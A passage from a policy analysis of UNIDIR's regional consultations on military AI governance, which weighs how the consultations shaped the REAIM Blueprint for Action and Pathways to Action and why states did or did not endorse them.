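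She also writes that participants across all five regions emphasized maintenance and long-term reliability more for electronic warfare than for any other system. But the combined share for these two measures was higher for the swarm in every region except Latin America and the Caribbean. In the Asia-Pacific, it was 32.6% for the swarm and 24.2% for electronic warfare. Her claim that performance and reliability were prominent for the swarm has better support, since reliability was the most popular measure in four regions.

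Participants spread their votes widely, and Afina takes this as a sign that states prefer a combination of safeguards to a single dominant one. That may well be true, but the voting rules would have produced a spread anyway, because participants could not give all three of their votes to one measure.

### Control, expertise and secrecy

Many participants wanted the supplier to hand over maintenance completely, but most of them said they lacked the staff and technical capacity to maintain advanced systems. A handover also makes it harder to hold the supplier to a promise of reliability, since the company could blame any later failure on the buyer's technicians. UNIDIR had deliberately included this conflict in the list. In other sessions, states asked for suppliers to pass on knowledge during and after a sale. That would allow a gradual handover, although training staff would take much longer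 than the two months in the scenario.

Outside auditors could supply expertise that a small defence ministry lacks and make the purchase more legitimate to the public, but they would also see military secrets. Participants suggested vetting the auditors, giving the audits to another government agency or a parliamentary body, or finding technical ways to protect confidential information.

Third-party review drew few votes, but this does not mean that participants were content to trust suppliers. At the round tables, participants called for testing that the state runs or at least approves. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, through their own experts or trusted outsiders. UNIDIR's list explicitly offered only testing by outsiders, and a measure for state-run or state-approved testing might have drawn many votes. But a state without its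 own experts cannot test the claims itself, and if it also keeps outsiders away, it has little to rely on except the supplier's word.

Small buyers may also be unable to negotiate good terms. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods. The Lieber Institute article predicts that if several major buyers adopted similar criteria, manufacturers would apply them to everything they sell. Smaller countries would then get better-designed systems without bargaining for them. They would still need to check for themselves whether the training data suited local conditions, a common worry about both the swarm and the decision-support system.

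### When a system works and still causes harm

In the second half of the exercise, participants reviewed an incident. In the first version, the AI system had worked as its operators intended, but its use had unintended consequences. Participants then also considered a malfunction. The Europe and North America meeting skipped this half for lack of time.

The two cases need different investigations. Jamming equipment could, for example, block an enemy's radios as instructed but also block those of nearby ambulances. Engineers would find no fault in the equipment, so investigators would have to examine the decision to use it. Participants wanted investigators to ask what legal advice the commander had considered, who and what was in the area, whether the operation was militarily necessary, and whether the rules of engagement were lawful. They also worried about automation bias, the tendency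 to trust a machine's output too readily, especially under time pressure. Investigators can look for this bias only if the armed forces record what influenced each decision at the time.

Participants proposed suspending the system immediately after an incident and sending in a forensic unit to retrace decisions and look for faults or enemy interference. They said governments should inform the public and neighbouring states, partly to counter disinformation, and could report the incident internationally so that others learn from it. The purchase contract should say who pays compensation. Participants warned that without clear liability after the sale, buyers in the Global South might have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier.

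To prevent further incidents, they suggested kill switches and zones where a system may not operate, such as around sensitive infrastructure and legally protected sites. A kill switch is most useful in a malfunction, since an operator has little reason to press it when the system is behaving normally. Better screen design could help in both cases. A decision-support system should show the commander whether civilians are present and the estimated collateral damage, and if it displays a "success rate", it should make clear what counts as success.

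Afina reports no second vote after the incident. In the first vote, digital forensics received only 3.7% to 7% in Africa, although investigators would depend on it after an accident. A second vote could have shown whether participants would give up another measure to get it.

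## How the meetings fed the summit documents, and why some states did not endorse them

Afina writes that South Korea captured the regional perspectives of 2024 in the Blueprint for Action. If so, the Blueprint should contain points that participants raised, and those points should have come from the consultations. Comparing the Blueprint with the Call to Action, which predates the consultations, helps test both conditions, but it cannot establish whether the consultations were the source.

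### From The Hague to Seoul

Much of what participants asked for in 2024 was already in REAIM's Call to Action (2023). Its 25 short paragraphs cover human responsibility for decisions, compliance with international law, training, capacity-building, national strategies, and cooperation with companies and universities. They include, at least in outline, all of the six points on which the regions broadly agreed in 2024 except regional dialogue.

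In REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), endorsers committed themselves to "global and regional dialogue" and accepted that regions have different security environments and are at different stages of adopting AI. This is the best textual evidence for Afina's claim, but a government that had just organised five regional meetings might have written such a passage regardless of what participants said.

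Four other themes from the consultations had mixed fortunes across the three summit documents:

| Theme | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional legal instruments | Regional frameworks, for data only | Regional instruments, "as appropriate", for all military AI | Absent |
| Capacity-building | Research, training and shared lessons | Also a way for developing countries to take full part in governance talks | Regional centres of excellence, knowledge hubs and technology cooperation |
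| Armed groups' access to AI | Absent | Controls to keep harmful capabilities from "irresponsible actors" | Only tampering with data by non-state actors |
| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Human control over decisions on their use | Absent |

The Blueprint's reference to regional instruments fits what African states said about the African Charter and what Latin American states said about human rights law. The Blueprint also names international humanitarian law and international human rights law, whereas the Call to Action refers only to international law in general. Capacity-building is much weaker evidence of the meetings' influence because the Call to Action already included it, and only the emphasis on developing countries' part in the negotiations was new.

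African participants told Afina in 2025 that they welcomed the attention to armed groups. However, the term "irresponsible actors" is vague and could include governments, and the Blueprint names non-state actors only in connection with weapons of mass destruction.

The Blueprint's nuclear passage was new to REAIM, but its wording predates the consultations. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit, according to *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). The first version of that declaration called for "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, and the Blueprint uses almost the same phrase. Officials in Singapore and Nairobi had raised nuclear risks in 2024, so the consultations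 may have encouraged South Korea to include the subject.

Some requests from 2024 did not make it into the Blueprint. It has nothing on law enforcement or organised crime, which had dominated the discussion in Santiago. States had also told Afina that they wanted to move beyond norms and political commitments to implementation. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) criticised the Blueprint for offering no guidance, money or institutions for implementation.

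States also had uneven access to the drafting process, and attending a regional meeting evidently did not guarantee a government a say in the wording. A few states told Afina that they had joined online consultations on the draft before the Seoul summit and appreciated the chance to comment. A few others first saw the text at the summit. Several wanted the host to circulate its first draft much earlier, though states recognised that a host might be unable to reconcile too many comments.

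This evidence supports a modest version of Afina's claim. South Korea wrote a document that reflects several of the participants' concerns, and the consultations probably contributed to the passages on regions. Showing more would require the successive drafts and states' comments on them.

### What A Coruña took from the 2025 round

Afina finished her second report before the A Coruña summit, so it contains no equivalent claim about Pathways to Action. It does list what participants wanted, which makes it easier to compare their wishes with that document.

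Participants mainly asked for practical guidance, and REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) provides more of it than either predecessor. It recommends that governments assess risks before deployment, write testing requirements into procurement, carry out legal reviews, keep audit trails and set up incident reporting. It also covers digital forensics and user interface design, both subjects of the tabletop exercise. But it mostly lists these measures without explaining how to carry them out. For example, it states that testing should be proportionate to benefits and risks, but not which tests a procurement official should demand or what failure rate to accept. It also doesn't include the reference documents that participants had requested, which would have set baseline expectations for suppliers.

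On industry, participants wanted a permanent network of companies and a joint effort to write guiding principles. Pathways to Action has a separate section on industry, academia and civil society. In it, endorsers agree to engage with their national industries and call on future summit hosts to work with companies on practical recommendations.

States had also asked for a REAIM strategy with short-, medium- and long-term goals. The text describes REAIM's role as a state-led platform where governments and others can develop and test ideas, but it sets no goals or timetable. States wanted a single international contact point for all REAIM matters. The text instead encourages each government to appoint a national one, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". This would help with a different problem, since some states had reported that no ministry was clearly responsible for military AI.

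The text describes REAIM as a complement to parallel initiatives. It takes note of two United Nations General Assembly resolutions and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, but does not set out how REAIM and the UN should divide the work.

Some points raised in the consultations closely match the text of Pathways to Action. Participants proposed a network of centres of excellence with regional hubs, and both terms appear in the text. Some raised artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, which the text also mentions. But Spain had other sources to draw on. Pathways to Action endorses a "responsible by design" approach and cites the REAIM Global Commission's 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. States had also sent the UN their written views by then. A passage that matches something said in Nairobi may have come from any of these sources.

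Because of its timing, the Latin American and Caribbean consultation is the least likely to have influenced Pathways to Action. It ended eight weeks before the summit, and that period included the end-of-year holidays and the time governments needed to clear the final text. States from the region had objected to the Blueprint's nuclear passage, and Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons. The omission looks like a concession to them, but it might equally have been a way to avoid an argument with nuclear-armed states. It also disappointed participants from other regions who wanted more attention to nuclear risk. The document opens with the benefits, although many Latin American states had wanted international discussions to focus mainly on risks.

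### Who endorsed the documents

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers of the Call to Action. The Dutch foreign minister had put the number at more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023).

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states endorsed the Blueprint, but did not name them. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) names nine, including the United States, France and Pakistan, and RSIS adds Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines.

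At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed Pathways to Action, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). By July 2026, the *A Coruña Declaration* page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) listed 45 endorsing countries.

| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All endorsers** | **57** | **61** | **45** |
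| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Chile | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Costa Rica | No | Not confirmed | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes |

Every state in the table except the two great powers hosted or co-hosted a regional consultation, and all of these hosts except Costa Rica endorsed Pathways to Action. Kenya and Pakistan are the most interesting cases because neither had endorsed the earlier Call to Action. Hosting may have led them to endorse Pathways to Action, or they may have offered to host because they were already interested.

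Ordinary participants were much less likely to endorse. Of the 17 African countries at the 2025 Nairobi consultation, only Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are on the Spanish list. Of the 14 Latin American and Caribbean countries at the 2024 Santiago consultation, only Chile and Ecuador are on it.

Only 33 of the 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action also endorsed Pathways to Action, which has 45 endorsers. The 24 that dropped out include Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar, Yemen, Poland and the three Baltic states. Morocco is the only Arab state that remains. Dawn reported that several people at the summit told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That explanation would fit Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, but it does not obviously fit the Arab states.

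China's withdrawal began earlier, in Seoul, where its delegation took part in the ministerial dialogue but declined to support the text. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that government representatives considered the Blueprint more action-oriented than the Call to Action. A more specific document gives a government more to object to, but this does not show which passage China disliked.

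### Reasons for holding back

Some states disagreed with REAIM's idea of "responsible" military AI. They told Afina that international discussions should not encourage lethal force and should concentrate on preventing AI from making weapons more lethal. Others replied that, given the nature of modern warfare, adopting AI is itself responsible, provided it complies with international law. The Call to Action partly reflects this second view, since it warns that failure to adopt AI in time may bring a military disadvantage. None of the three documents lists greater lethality as a benefit, so the objection applies more to the discussions around them than to the texts.

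The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told reporters at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn. They want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead. A non-binding document does little to solve this, because a state that holds back gets no assurance that others will do the same. Some participants in the consultations also complained that states could implement the documents selectively, and that the texts did not set different expectations for countries that build advanced systems and those that do not.

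The nuclear dispute was narrower. Latin America and the Caribbean is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and some of its states feared that the Blueprint's wording could legitimise nuclear weapons, because a rule about who controls them implies accepting their existence. South Korea had included a disclaimer that the passage did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, but this was evidently not enough. Representatives from other regions considered nuclear risk a "low hanging fruit" on which informal dialogue could make early progress.

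Two months after China declined to endorse the Blueprint, the Chinese and American presidents agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make decisions on using nuclear weapons, as RSIS notes. This gives some reason for optimism, but the Blueprint's wording is broader than that agreement because it also covers actions that inform such a decision, such as processing early-warning data. States may find it much harder to agree on the scope of human control than on the principle.

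Other objections concerned REAIM as a forum. A significant number of states in several regions doubted that an initiative outside the United Nations could last as a place for talks between governments. The UN has known rules of procedure and universal membership, while REAIM's hosts decide whom to invite, and some states did not know how they chose. Small foreign ministries also have few people to send, and many would give priority to the First Committee. Some governments worried that discussions they had been unable to attend would affect their positions at the UN.

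Supporters valued REAIM because it is informal and open to companies, which can explain what the technology does and how they might put principles into practice. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, makes the general case for involving companies: they make design choices long before a system reaches the armed forces, so states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. However, SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the risk that companies in multilateral talks will bend policy towards their own interests. This risk is greater in a forum with few procedural rules, and critics had already complained that REAIM had too few.

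Some participants considered REAIM Western-led, and some suspected double standards. The organisers can point to South Korea's role from the start and to partners such as Kenya, Pakistan and Chile, but the lists of endorsers better support the critics' view. European states (excluding Türkiye and the South Caucasus) made up 31 of the 57 endorsers in 2023 and 28 of the 45 in 2026. Their share rose from 54% to 62% despite two rounds of regional consultations.

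Many governments did not object to the substance but were not ready to endorse the documents. Those without a national policy on military AI were reluctant to endorse an international text before they had one. This is somewhat circular, because both the Call to Action and the Blueprint encourage states to write such policies. Endorsement could require clearance from several ministries, and the organisers sometimes complicated this by sending parallel invitations to different parts of the same government. Officials also moved to new posts and took their knowledge of REAIM with them. Visa problems and the reliance on English were further obstacles.

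Slow clearance is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since a host can circulate drafts earlier and keep the text open for signature. Ten states endorsed the text after the summit in Spain, which suggests that extra time helps.

Afina observes that many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations, and concludes that refusing to endorse did not necessarily mean a lack of political will to engage. Costa Rica's record fits this conclusion, since it co-hosted the Santiago meeting without having endorsed the Call to Action. But attendance is a weak measure of commitment, because it requires little of a government and some officials may have come mainly to monitor a process they distrusted.

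### Claimed effects at home

Participants told Afina that, beyond gaining endorsements, the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed national policies, guidelines for armed forces and legal reviews of new weapons. Participants in Nairobi in 2025 made the most ambitious claim, that the 2024 consultations had made a difference. They cited as proof the many African strategies covering military AI that had appeared, or that governments had begun work on, in 2024 and 2025.

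The timing is consistent with the consultations having prompted governments to write strategies, but other explanations fit equally well. The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in mid-2024, which gave governments a separate reason to write their own, and the UN's request for national views on military AI followed within months. The people who credited the consultations had attended them, and officials from countries that stayed away were not there to report whether they had written strategies too. Comparing countries that attended with those that did not would be a better test, although governments already planning a strategy may have been more likely to attend.

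The smaller claims are easier to believe. Participants said that REAIM had brought different institutions within their governments together on legal reviews, data security and certification. An invitation to a consultation could plausibly do this, since whoever prepares the national position has to talk to the defence ministry and the lawyers.

### REAIM and the United Nations after A Coruña

Before the second round began, RSIS had suggested making the regional consultations permanent. It also proposed working groups on particular issues, each led by one of the Seoul summit's five co-hosts (Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom), and suggested that states that had endorsed the Blueprint fund a wider mandate for the REAIM Global Commission. Part of its argument for regional work was that governments might prefer to fund a regional effort over a global structure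 in which they have less influence. But RSIS expected ASEAN's preference for non-interference to complicate work on legal reviews in Southeast Asia.

The organisers held a second round of consultations in 2025 but did not create a permanent structure. Pathways to Action encourages regional workshops and tabletop exercises but does not commit future hosts to organising them. As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have announced a third round before the 2027 summit in Nairobi.

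Meanwhile, the UN process has grown, with help from REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea. They led the resolution that the First Committee passed in November 2024, which RSIS saw as a way to embed REAIM's ideas in a larger forum. The General Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239 and followed it with resolution 80/58. In June 2026, the UN held three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, described the UN discussions as a new forum on global governance and norms for military AI.

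Civil society organisations also took part in those exchanges, including the campaign group Privacy International (*Time to address the human rights implications of AI*, 2026). REAIM's supporters had defended it largely as the place where states could hear from people outside government. If the UN continues to invite them, a small foreign ministry that can afford to attend only one set of meetings will have less reason to choose REAIM.
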